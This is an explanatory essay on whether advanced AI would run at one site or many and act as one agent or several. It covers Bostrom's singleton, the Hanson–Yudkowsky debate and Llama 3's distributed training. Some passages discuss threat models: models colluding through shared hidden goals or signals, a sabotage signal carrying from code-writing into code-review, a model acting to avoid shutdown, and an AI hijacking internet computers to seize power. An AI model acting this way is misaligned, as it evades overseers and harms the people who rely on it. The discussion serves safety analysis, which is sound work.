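# Would advanced AI be a single agent or a network spread across many machines?

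## What "one agent" and "many machines" mean

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. People who study how it could cause a catastrophe have pictured it in several forms. Some describe a single program in one laboratory that outwits its makers. Others describe a single program whose parts run in data centres on several continents. Still others describe many AI systems that can do together what none of them can do alone.

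These pictures conflate three questions: whether the computation happens at one site or at several distant ones, whether the system acts as one party or as several, and whether anything else has enough power to oppose it. Answering one of these doesn't answer the other two.

### Place, agency and rivals

The terms "localised" and "distributed" describe only where a system runs. A localised system runs at one site, and a distributed system runs at several distant ones.

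Agency is harder to define. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defines an agent, for practical use in law, as an entity or collection of entities that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. A system is unified, then, if its parts act on one set of goals and share the information they need to do so, and plural if they act as several parties. Unity comes in degrees, and a firm whose departments work against each other is only partly unified.

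A bank's database shows how a distributed system can be unified. Suppose the bank keeps five copies of its ledger in five cities, so that a fire in one city cannot destroy its records. A customer with £100 and an accomplice with a second card each try to withdraw £80 from the same account at the same moment in different cities. If each copy approved withdrawals alone, the bank would pay out £160. To prevent this, database designers require three of the five copies to approve each withdrawal. Any two groups of three must share at least one copy, and that copy will reject the second withdrawal because it has already recorded the first. This rule makes withdrawals slower, because each one has to wait for messages to travel between cities. And if a broken cable cuts off one or two copies from the rest, those copies cannot approve any withdrawals.

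*Spanner* (Epstein, Fikes and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google database that stores data at sites around the world but processes transactions as if there were one ledger and one clock. The database shows that distance alone does not split a system into several. It has no goals, though, so it is unified only in the sense that its parts never contradict each other.

A shared office is the opposite case. Two law firms that rent desks on the same floor share a printer and an internet connection, but they may represent opposite sides of a lawsuit and keep their files from each other. They are two agents in one place, and moving their desks closer together would not make them one agent.

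The usual word for a power without rivals is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. Bostrom (2005) defined it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. An AI stronger than each of its competitors would not qualify if they could bring it down together. On Bostrom's account, even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

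A singleton need not be unified. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue quite different aims. He even counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, because he regards the values and their holders together as an "agency" in a broad sense. That stretches the word "agency" a long way, which is another reason not to treat "singleton" and "unified" as synonyms. An AI could also be perfectly unified without being a singleton, if a dozen other agents were equally powerful.

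### A chatbot with a million users

Most of the technical vocabulary comes up in one ordinary case, a company that offers a chatbot to a million people.

The chatbot uses a model, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. What the function does depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, the company adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's predictions. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model.

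To run the model, the company loads the weights onto accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so the company splits them over several. One full set of loaded weights is called a replica. A replica serves many users at once. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on routing chatbot traffic between regions, puts the limit at tens of requests at a time, because a single request can take up several gigabytes of memory.

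Suppose that at the busiest moment one user in a hundred is waiting for a reply, and that each replica handles 50 requests at once and fills one machine with eight accelerators. Real values vary a great deal with the model and the hardware. The company then needs 200 replicas. Xia and colleagues give a price of $37.56 an hour for a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, on a three-year contract with Amazon's cloud service. At that price, the 200 machines would cost about $7,500 an hour, while a private machine for every user would cost more than $37 million an hour.

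So the users share replicas, but each has a separate context, which is the text and other data the model works from. It includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has added. An instance is one running use of the model with its own context. At the busiest moment, the company is running ten thousand instances of one model on 200 replicas.

Successive messages in the same conversation may also go to different replicas, because a program called a load balancer spreads incoming messages over the servers. A post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares the service to an agency of cloned writers. The client sends in a line of a script, and whichever clone is free writes the next line. That clone may write ten words for other clients for every word it writes for this one. Because the clones are identical, the client never notices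 when a different one takes over.

The servers may also be far apart. A site is one data-centre campus, whose machines share a fast local network, and a company with users around the world usually has replicas at several sites. Latency, the time a signal takes from one machine to another, reaches up to 200 milliseconds between regions, according to Xia and colleagues. A web page takes only tens of milliseconds to prepare, so sending the request to another continent could take longer than preparing the page. A chatbot's reply takes seconds or tens of seconds, so the added delay is hardly noticeable. Sending requests to other regions can also save money, because people in different time zones are awake at different hours. In a sample of real chatbot traffic from five regions, Xia and colleagues found that the load within a single region varied by a factor of between 2.9 and 32.6, while the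 total over all five varied by a factor of only 1.3. They estimated that buying enough machines for the worldwide peak, rather than for each region's own peak, would cut costs by 40.5%.

Arbel and colleagues write that a single conversation may involve data centres on several continents. That is possible, but Xia and colleagues described the usual practice in 2025 as serving each region from its own machines, and presented their own design as a departure from it.

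The chatbot as a service is therefore distributed, although each replica normally sits at one site, and it has many rivals. It is harder to say whether the service is unified, because it is unclear whether to count the model, a replica or an instance as one thing. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, each conversation has its own interlocutor. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, starts from the hardware, where the computations for many replies interleave on the same chips. He argues that if such computations could produce consciousness at all, one could coherently hold that a cluster contains many interwoven minds, or that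 it contains at most one, and he sees no clear way to decide. Questions about agency can be addressed without settling this. Arbel and colleagues count agents by how they behave, whether or not anything in the machine is conscious.

### When two AIs are "the same"

Two AIs can be "the same" in several senses, though people often treat this as one question. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* takes any two actions, which may be as small as single tokens, and distinguishes the ways in which they can belong to one AI.

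"The same weights" can mean that two actions come from models with exactly the same numbers. It can also be used more loosely for models that share a pretraining run, the long first phase of training on a huge body of text, even if the developer later adjusted them for different jobs. The looser meaning matters because models that share a pretraining run may also share faults. If one has learned to pursue hidden goals while appearing to behave, the other is more likely to have learned this too, and the two may find it easier to agree on a signal that a human would miss.

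Two actions have the same context when they respond to the same text. They can also share activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. In the standard design of language models, the activations at each point depend only on the text up to that point, so two actions share activations when the same model produces both and their contexts begin with the same text. The post gives an example where this matters for safety. A developer has a model write some code, then adds an instruction at the end of the same context to check that code for security flaws. If the activations on the original request contain a signal that now is the time to sabotage, that signal is available both when the model writes the code and when it checks it. If the developer had instead put a new instruction at the *start* of the context for the check, the model would have computed all the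 later activations afresh.

By this test, even strangers' conversations with the chatbot overlap a little. The company puts the same instructions at the start of each one, and serving systems can store the results of processing them and reuse those results in other conversations.

Two instances can also share a memory, such as a searchable set of notes. Since a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, these notes may be the only place where plans can develop from one instance to the next.

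Sameness of reward applies during reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When actions are scored jointly, training favours actions that fit together. The post adds a related but looser sense, sameness of role. If a model writes code in some contexts and criticises code in others, and is trained differently for each, it may behave like two agents, provided it can tell which context it is in. The post leaves open how much sameness of role matters.

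A system can easily be one agent in one sense and several in another. A developer could have Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT take turns in one conversation and score them as a single player. Two instances of GPT could work on separate parts of a maths problem and earn a reward only if the combined answer is right. One model could also play the red, blue and green players in a game, with a separate score for each colour.

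| Case | Weights | Context | Activations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers' chats with one chatbot | Same | Same opening instructions, then different | Same for the opening, then different | None while in use |
| Claude and GPT taking turns, scored as one player | Different | Same | Different | Same |
| Two GPT instances on parts of one maths problem | Same | Different | Different | Same |
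| One model playing red, blue and green | Same | Same | Same | Different |

None of these is the same as being unified. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two. But suppose each twin is content as long as *either* of them gets what she wants. Then punishing one leaves both content, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one. Only the twins' goals differ between the two cases. By the same reasoning, identical weights do not make two instances one agent. Whether copies of a model share goals is an empirical question, and it is hard to check. An operator can look up which site a replica runs at, but researchers mostly have to infer goals from behaviour, and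 two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Why threat models depend on the answers

A threat model describes how a system could cause harm and what might prevent it. Where the system runs affects whether anyone could find the machines and switch them off. Whether it acts as one agent or many affects testing and containment. A test of one instance before release may miss what a thousand instances would do together, and a barrier between instances is more useful if they would otherwise cooperate. The existence of rivals affects what happens after a failure. Bostrom observes that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton would have no rivals to do this. Bargaining depends on what the agent is, because a promise has to reach whatever has the goals. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve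 the weights of the models it retires, partly because a model might otherwise act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can have the intended effect only if the weights are the right unit. If the agent is a single conversation, or a swarm of instances with a common memory, preserving the weights may not give it anything it wants.

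## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about who would gain power once machines became more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks, a sudden rise they nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected many projects and firms to advance together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a transcript of a 2011 live debate, and later summaries.

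Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster. They called Yudkowsky's scenario "local", meaning that a single project would keep the gains, whether its computers were in one room or on five continents.

### An AI that improves itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps using its tools to build better ones. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it can enter most industries at once and dominate them. He asked what could persuade an investor that this would work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he had his team build tools that would help it build more tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.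 Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought this kind of loop left out the most important part, the brain. Evolution built the human brain, and people then used it, nearly unchanged, to accumulate knowledge, but an AI could change its own equivalent. Suppose a programmer gives it the ordinary job of writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI relies on such a method itself, it can install the new one and start its next job as a slightly better programmer.

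Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, earnings grow in proportion to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, so the curve is exponential, y = e^(mt). Human technology already seemed to grow roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if technology stayed on the same curve once computers that were themselves improving did the research.

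Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement can stall. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code, but this speeds it up only once, perhaps by half. In a nuclear pile, a small difference determines whether the reaction grows. It dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, but grows if each leads to 1.0006. Yudkowsky expected AI self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

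Hanson found this unpersuasive because in a real economy dozens of factors speed each other up or slow each other down, and the combined result is usually steady exponential growth. Anyone can model an explosion by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out the rest. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the path in advance, so his argument gives a reason to take an explosion seriously but no estimate of how likely one is.

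### Whether the others could keep up

Fast growth would not produce a single winner if the leader's discoveries spread quickly to everyone else. Yudkowsky therefore needed a second argument, about trade between AIs.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. He argued that even if both run the same source code, their thoughts are now effectively in different languages, and they would need a special language to exchange them. Exchange would be even harder between AIs with different designs. A programmer in 2008 could buy a database of chess games but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in. An improvement to one AI's code would be just as hard to sell to an AI with different code. So each AI would do its own learning, and the one that learned to improve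 itself would keep the benefit.

Hanson answered that this described a young field. New technologies tend to start in many different styles and then converge, as cars did after years of competition from steam-powered models. He expected that once AI became a commercial product, firms would adopt common standards and share improvements, and loners who started from scratch would fall behind.

Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky overrated design. He argued that an intelligent system needs content, by which he meant the particular knowledge and habits of attention that let it deal with the world. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people got many details right one at a time. Nobody, he argued, expects a theorist to discover the mathematical secret of New York, build a far better city and take over the world with the profits. His favourite AI project was Cyc, whose staff had spent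 decades typing in common-sense facts by hand.

By 2011 Hanson had reduced the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking were. For Yudkowsky's scenario to happen, one team would have to find an insight so powerful that its AI could then find the next ones faster than all the other teams that shared their results. The AI would then have to learn the world's practical knowledge faster than the rest of the world combined. Computers' general advantages over brains, such as speed and editable code, would not help it win, because every competing team would have them too.

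Both men appealed to history. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy but enormously different power over the world, which suggested to him that a few changes in design could produce a huge jump. Hanson attributed the jump to language and culture, which allowed people to pass on what they learned. He preferred to compare AI with three occasions when growth suddenly and lastingly sped up: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more widely each time, mainly because, he thought, information leaked more easily. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and Hanson himself called the evidence weak, but Yudkowsky's preferred precedents were only two, the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

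They also disagreed about how much of the rise had to happen in secret. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to world domination, and Yudkowsky was proposing that this would take about a week. Yudkowsky replied that people would spend some years bringing the AI up to the critical point, and that it would then need to grow by only two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology. He added that a rise lasting two years would still support his case. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years. A slower rise makes his conclusion depend much more on secrecy and security, which have little to do with the mathematics of self-improvement.

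### From a lead to a singleton

Yudkowsky used Bostrom's term "singleton" for the outcome he had in mind. He called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to leave one party with the *option* of becoming a singleton. He distinguished three cases. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody gets the option, even if projects share nothing. In the second, progress is steeper, and a leader can dominate if projects hoard their discoveries but not if they trade them. In the third, progress has cliffs, so a project that has shared everything it knows can make one more discovery that would let it take over the world. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the third case.

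Hanson worried that talk of total war could help cause one, because groups that believe they are in a total war stop cooperating. Yudkowsky accepted that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling, but only in the steeper landscape, where the result depends on sharing.

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world, would use it. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), restates his reasoning and replies to it. Bostrom argues that people with such a lead might hesitate to use it because their desires may be satisfied before they own everything, they may be confused or unsure, and they have trouble coordinating their own side. An AI might have none of these inhibitions. It would also have no employees to leak its methods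 or work for themselves, and rivals who did learn its methods would need time to switch to them. On this account, an AI could make permanent a lead that a human government would waste.

Wu accepts much of this but denies that the first project to reach superintelligence would necessarily have a decisive advantage. That depends on the size of its lead, since no level of ability guarantees dominance by itself. The leader may also face diminishing returns while others catch up, or may not know that some competitors exist. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, but having the bomb did not give it control of the world. During such a delay, Wu argues, rivals can work from the same published science, and they need only enough capability to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the means to dominate.

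The point about resistance is good, but the atomic bomb is a poor test of Bostrom's argument. The people who ran the United States had exactly the inhibitions that Bostrom lists, so we can learn little from their restraint about what an AI in the same position would do. Wu also appeals to physical limits such as energy, and estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, drew more than 164,000 watts, compared with 20 for a human player. Energy limits would slow the leader's rivals as well as the leader, and the rivals gain only if the leader reaches the limit first.

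Wu also replies that if a self-improving AI needs only a few basic principles, as Yudkowsky assumed, small teams in many places could build one, and several might do so in secret. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, and there were a great many such computers. For a single AI to win, the first one would have to shut out the others before they got started. Yudkowsky suggested it could do this by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against later AIs.

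Bostrom and Wu both assume that the parts of an AI have the same interests as the whole, and Wu writes that betrayal would therefore never happen inside one. This is true by definition of a perfectly unified agent. But an AI that expands by running thousands of copies of itself is unified only if the copies share its goals, and identical weights do not guarantee that. If their goals differ, the AI faces something like an employer's problem of getting staff to act in its interests, and it loses part of its advantage over human organisations.

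### How the predictions turned out

Some of the predictions from 2008 can now be checked, although neither man wrote them down in a form that makes scoring easy.

Yudkowsky better predicted which kinds of AI would succeed. Hanson thought brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, was somewhat more likely to arrive first, but it remains far off while AI has advanced rapidly. He also thought Cyc was promising. Yudkowsky dismissed it as a collection of English words with no understanding behind them, and language models have since surpassed it at nearly everything without importing its facts. In 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

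Hanson was right about hardware, and Yudkowsky was badly wrong. Hanson had written that most successes in AI came when computing became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, largely because its makers used graphics processors to train a much bigger network than before. For most of the following decade, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later attributed the huge spending to researchers' failure to find a cleverer method, rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody knows how little hardware a human-level mind could run on. But his 2008 view would have led someone to underestimate how much the next decade's progress would depend on buying more chips.

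The evidence on sharing mostly favours Hanson. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and a published improvement to it can help systems that handle text, speech or images. Engineers can connect a vision network to a language model, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, though averaging generally works only when both models began from the same partly trained network. When models come from separate training runs, developers mostly transfer learning between them by training one on the other's text output. So Yudkowsky had a point about the two AIs and the apple. But he was wrong to infer that progress would stay inside one project, because much of it spreads through papers, data and engineers who change jobs.

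Yudkowsky's strongest point is about generality. He understood Hanson to be forecasting many specialised AIs that together surpass any person, although none does so alone, and admitted that he might have misread him. The engineer Eric Drexler later developed a similar picture. Yudkowsky thought the forecast about as plausible as an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. An AI that could do human-quality research in biology would need abilities that would also let it learn many other jobs. Language models have largely confirmed this. One model can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine, tasks for which developers used to build separate systems.

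It is harder to say who was right about the value of accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying a single human game, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a victory for design over content. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without much content. Since then the most general systems have been language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written. That fits Hanson's emphasis on content, but both men were wrong about the method that succeeded. Hanson said in 2008 that it was "pure fantasy" to think anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and Yudkowsky had told an enthusiast that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks.

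Looking back on the debate in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that AI based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled up and become general much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a sign that events could be more extreme than his own forecasts. He remained confident that an AI well above the level of the best human thinkers could climb to superintelligence, but he now allowed that ability might also rise quickly before that point just because developers used more hardware and longer training. In that case, the winner might be one of a handful of rich companies watching each other closely, rather than a small group with a clever idea, which could not afford the hardware and training.

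This record doesn't settle the central question, because it comes mostly from years in which people did nearly all the work of improving AI, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens when an AI does that work itself. Hanson's correct predictions about hardware and sharing make a secret rise from a basement less likely. They are weaker evidence against a rise inside a company that already owns the hardware and has stopped publishing its methods.

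### Power and place

Neither Yudkowsky's argument for a single winner nor Hanson's for a whole economy depends on how widely the machines are spread. Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves too slowly to matter until it breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cloud. The extra computing power then pushes its self-improvement past the critical point. He imagined a successful AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Such an AI might start at one site and end up on machines all over the world, and he would still have called its rise local. In Hanson's economy, hundreds of competing AIs could rent space in the same building.

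Hanson being right would not rule out a singleton either, since a singleton can contain many separate agents. Yudkowsky hoped that if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, emulated human minds would set up a central authority controlled by majority vote.

Where the computers are located depends on costs that any winner would face. Hanson recalled that in the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. Sharing turned out to require so much administration that people bought personal computers instead, and by 2008 computing was becoming less local again. Hanson saw no general law that pushed production towards one place or many.

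Yudkowsky gave a reason to think distance would matter to a single mind, although he used it for another purpose. He argued that a thousand scientists cannot match one mind that has read all their papers, because people share ideas slowly, in words, while the parts of one mind exchange them directly. But an AI on hijacked computers around the world would have slow connections between its parts. The more widely it spread, the more it might resemble the thousand scientists. Whether it could still work as one mind would depend on how much data its parts had to exchange and how fast the links between them were.

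## Llama 3: training one model on 16,384 chips at one site

Engineers who train large language models spread a single calculation over thousands of chips, so they have to know how much data the parts of the system exchange. Few have described a large training run in as much detail as Meta's Llama team did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest model, Llama 3 405B, has 405 billion weights. Developers have since trained on 100,000 chips or more, and Meta has changed how it deals with failures, but engineers still divide a model among chips in much the same way.

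Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, all in one building. Each server holds eight chips, connected directly by very fast links. Two servers share a rack, 192 racks make up a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods make up the full cluster of 24,576 chips, more than the run needed. Chips in different servers exchange data over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second. The network between pods has only a seventh of the capacity it would need for every chip to send at full speed at once, so the engineers had to plan which chips would exchange the most data.

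### One training step

Training repeats a short procedure called a step. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token. A program then compares the predictions with the real text and, in the backward pass, works back through the model layer by layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These numbers, one for each weight, are called gradients. A program called the optimiser uses them to adjust every weight slightly, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights.

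The time a step takes follows from simple arithmetic. On the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for each token, or two operations. The backward pass needs about twice as many, which makes six in total. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens and raised them to 16 million after the first 2.87 trillion tokens of training. A step at that size requires

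6 × 405 billion × 16 million ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 operations.

Meta measured about 400 trillion operations a second on each chip, which is 41% of the theoretical maximum. Together, the 16,384 chips performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second, and a training step took about six seconds.

The whole run used 15.6 trillion tokens, so it needed more than a million steps. At the same speed and without interruptions, it would take about 67 days. A single chip would need roughly 3,000 years, and it couldn't hold the model anyway. At two bytes each, the weights fill 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the gradients, the optimiser's records and the activations.

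### Four ways to divide the work, and a fifth

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. A layer mostly multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called matrices, and *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) explained how to divide them. Suppose two chips share two matrices that the model applies one after the other. One chip takes the left half of the first matrix and the top half of the second, and the other chip takes the remaining halves. Each chip can work through its halves without data from the other, but its result is only part of a sum, so the chips have to add their results together before the calculation can continue. This happens twice in every layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass.

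Meta split each layer over eight chips. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the chips must exchange and add up about 270 megabytes of results at a time, and each chip does this about 500 times in a six-second training step. Doing this over the links between servers would add nearly five seconds to the step unless the chips could do other work in the meantime, so Meta kept each group of eight inside one server.

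Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Meta spread the 126 layers of Llama 3 405B over 16 groups of eight chips. Each group runs its layers and sends the activations to the next group. On the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Pipeline parallelism takes much less communication than splitting every layer, because groups exchange data only when passing it from one group's layers to the next.

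The drawback of a pipeline is idle time. When a step starts, the last group is idle until the first sequence has passed through the other 15. Narayanan and colleagues calculated that the idle time, as a fraction of the useful time, is (p − 1)/m, where p is the number of groups and m is the number of pieces the engineers cut the batch into. With 16 groups and 16 sequences, this is 15/16, so the chips would be idle for almost half of each step. Engineers can reduce the idle time by giving each group several short stretches of layers from different parts of the model. With four stretches per group, the fraction falls to 15/64, but the groups have to exchange four times as much data. Meta used this kind of schedule.

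Sixteen groups of eight chips, 128 in total, hold one replica of the model. Data parallelism adds more replicas and gives each of them different text. The run had 128 replicas, and each processed 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch. Before the optimiser can adjust the weights, the chips have to add up the gradients from all the replicas, so that every replica makes the same adjustment. The gradients come to about 13 gigabytes for each chip, and returning the updated weights adds about half that amount. The chips need to synchronise this data only once per step and can send much of it while they are still calculating, so data parallelism works better over slow links than the other methods Meta used.

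Expert parallelism applies only to a design called a mixture of experts. Part of each layer consists of many alternative blocks, the "experts", and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Engineers put the experts on different chips, so in every such layer the chips have to send each token's activations to its chosen experts and then collect the results. This takes frequent exchanges between many pairs of chips, and the router's choices determine which pairs are busiest. Meta wanted stable training for Llama 3, so it instead built a "dense" model, in which every token uses all the weights. Companies also use expert parallelism to run finished models.

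Near the end of the run, Meta trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens and added context parallelism, which divides one long text among several chips. In every layer, these chips share intermediate results so that each part of the text can affect the processing of later parts. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, still treats combining tensor, pipeline, data and context parallelism as a standard way to train very large models on very long texts.

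| Method | What the engineers divide | What the chips exchange | How often | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Each layer | Partial results | Four times per layer for each piece of the batch | The fastest, inside one server |
| Expert | The experts within a layer | Activations of single tokens | In every layer with experts, on both passes | Fast |
| Context | A long text | Intermediate results for each part of the text | In every layer | Fast |
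| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Activations and gradients | Wherever one group's layers end | Slower, between servers |
| Data | The batch of text | Gradients and updated weights | Once per step | The slowest of the five |

### Thousands of chips in lockstep

Meta's run was synchronous: no replica could start the next step until all had contributed their gradients, so one slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Such chips were hard to find because the delay often looked like a slow network. The run's speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. When tens of thousands of chips paused or started together, the building's power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant.

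Lockstep also made the run easy to interrupt. Over 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or to change the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148, faults in the chips' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Chip and memory faults of all kinds caused 268 of the unexpected stops, or 64%. Meta gave the figure as 58.7%, which does not match its own counts.

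A single broken chip could stop the whole run because the other chips could not complete the step without its results. The chips therefore regularly saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else needed to continue. After a failure, they could resume from the last checkpoint, so the run lost only the work done since then. Automated tools handled almost all of this, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. Meta reported that the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If that holds for the 54 days, the run lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average.

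Other large runs have done at least as well. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95–97% for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 unexpected ones in the Llama 3 run.

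Some faults are worse than a crash because the chip keeps running but produces wrong results. On the 32,000-chip job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights, out of the model's 2 trillion, jumped to values above 10 million. Because replicas add up their gradients, a bad number from one server can end up in every copy of the model.

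### Keeping the run going when a part fails

Full restarts waste much more training time as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart. With 10-minute restarts, the cluster trains for only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Restarts take longer on larger clusters partly because the chips must reconnect to each other, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta had already rewritten the software that handles these connections, and its engineers described the new version in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025).

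The estimate of one failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. At the failure rate of the 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip cluster with eight chips per server would fail about once every 50 minutes. Full restarts would then leave about 80% of the time for training. Still, bigger clusters lose a larger share of their time because they fail more often and take longer to restart.

Meta's solution was to restart only the part that failed. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas with thousands of chips each. When a chip fails, its replica drops out and the others go on training with less text per step. Once repaired, the replica copies the latest weights from the others while they process the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes a zero for every gradient, which leaves the sum unchanged, so all the replicas make the same adjustment and begin the next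 step with identical weights. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, and the researchers calculated that useful training time would rise to 80%. They checked the effect on the model's quality with only 256 chips and extrapolated from there, finding no significant loss, though training became somewhat less steady.

Such a cluster consists of thousands of separate servers, and engineers can replace any of them without starting training over. But during Llama 3's training, the servers depended on each other so closely that when one failed, the rest stopped, as if the cluster were a single machine. The newer design shows that servers can form one system without depending on each other this closely. It works more like the bank's ledger, which stays in use when one copy is cut off. The cluster is unified only in the same limited sense as the bank's database,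 because in both training designs the replicas work towards one shared set of weights and agree on each change to it.

### How big a single site can be

A cluster of 100,000 chips is too large for one building. In Meta's network, a signal between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore kept each replica within one building and sent only the gradients and other occasional traffic between buildings. The buildings are close together, so the cluster is still in one location. Training one model across distant sites requires further changes because the links are even slower.

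Single sites now have far more power than Llama 3 needed. Its chips could together draw about 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest AI site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases these estimates on evidence such as satellite images and building permits, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates for the three sites are close enough that their true order could be different.

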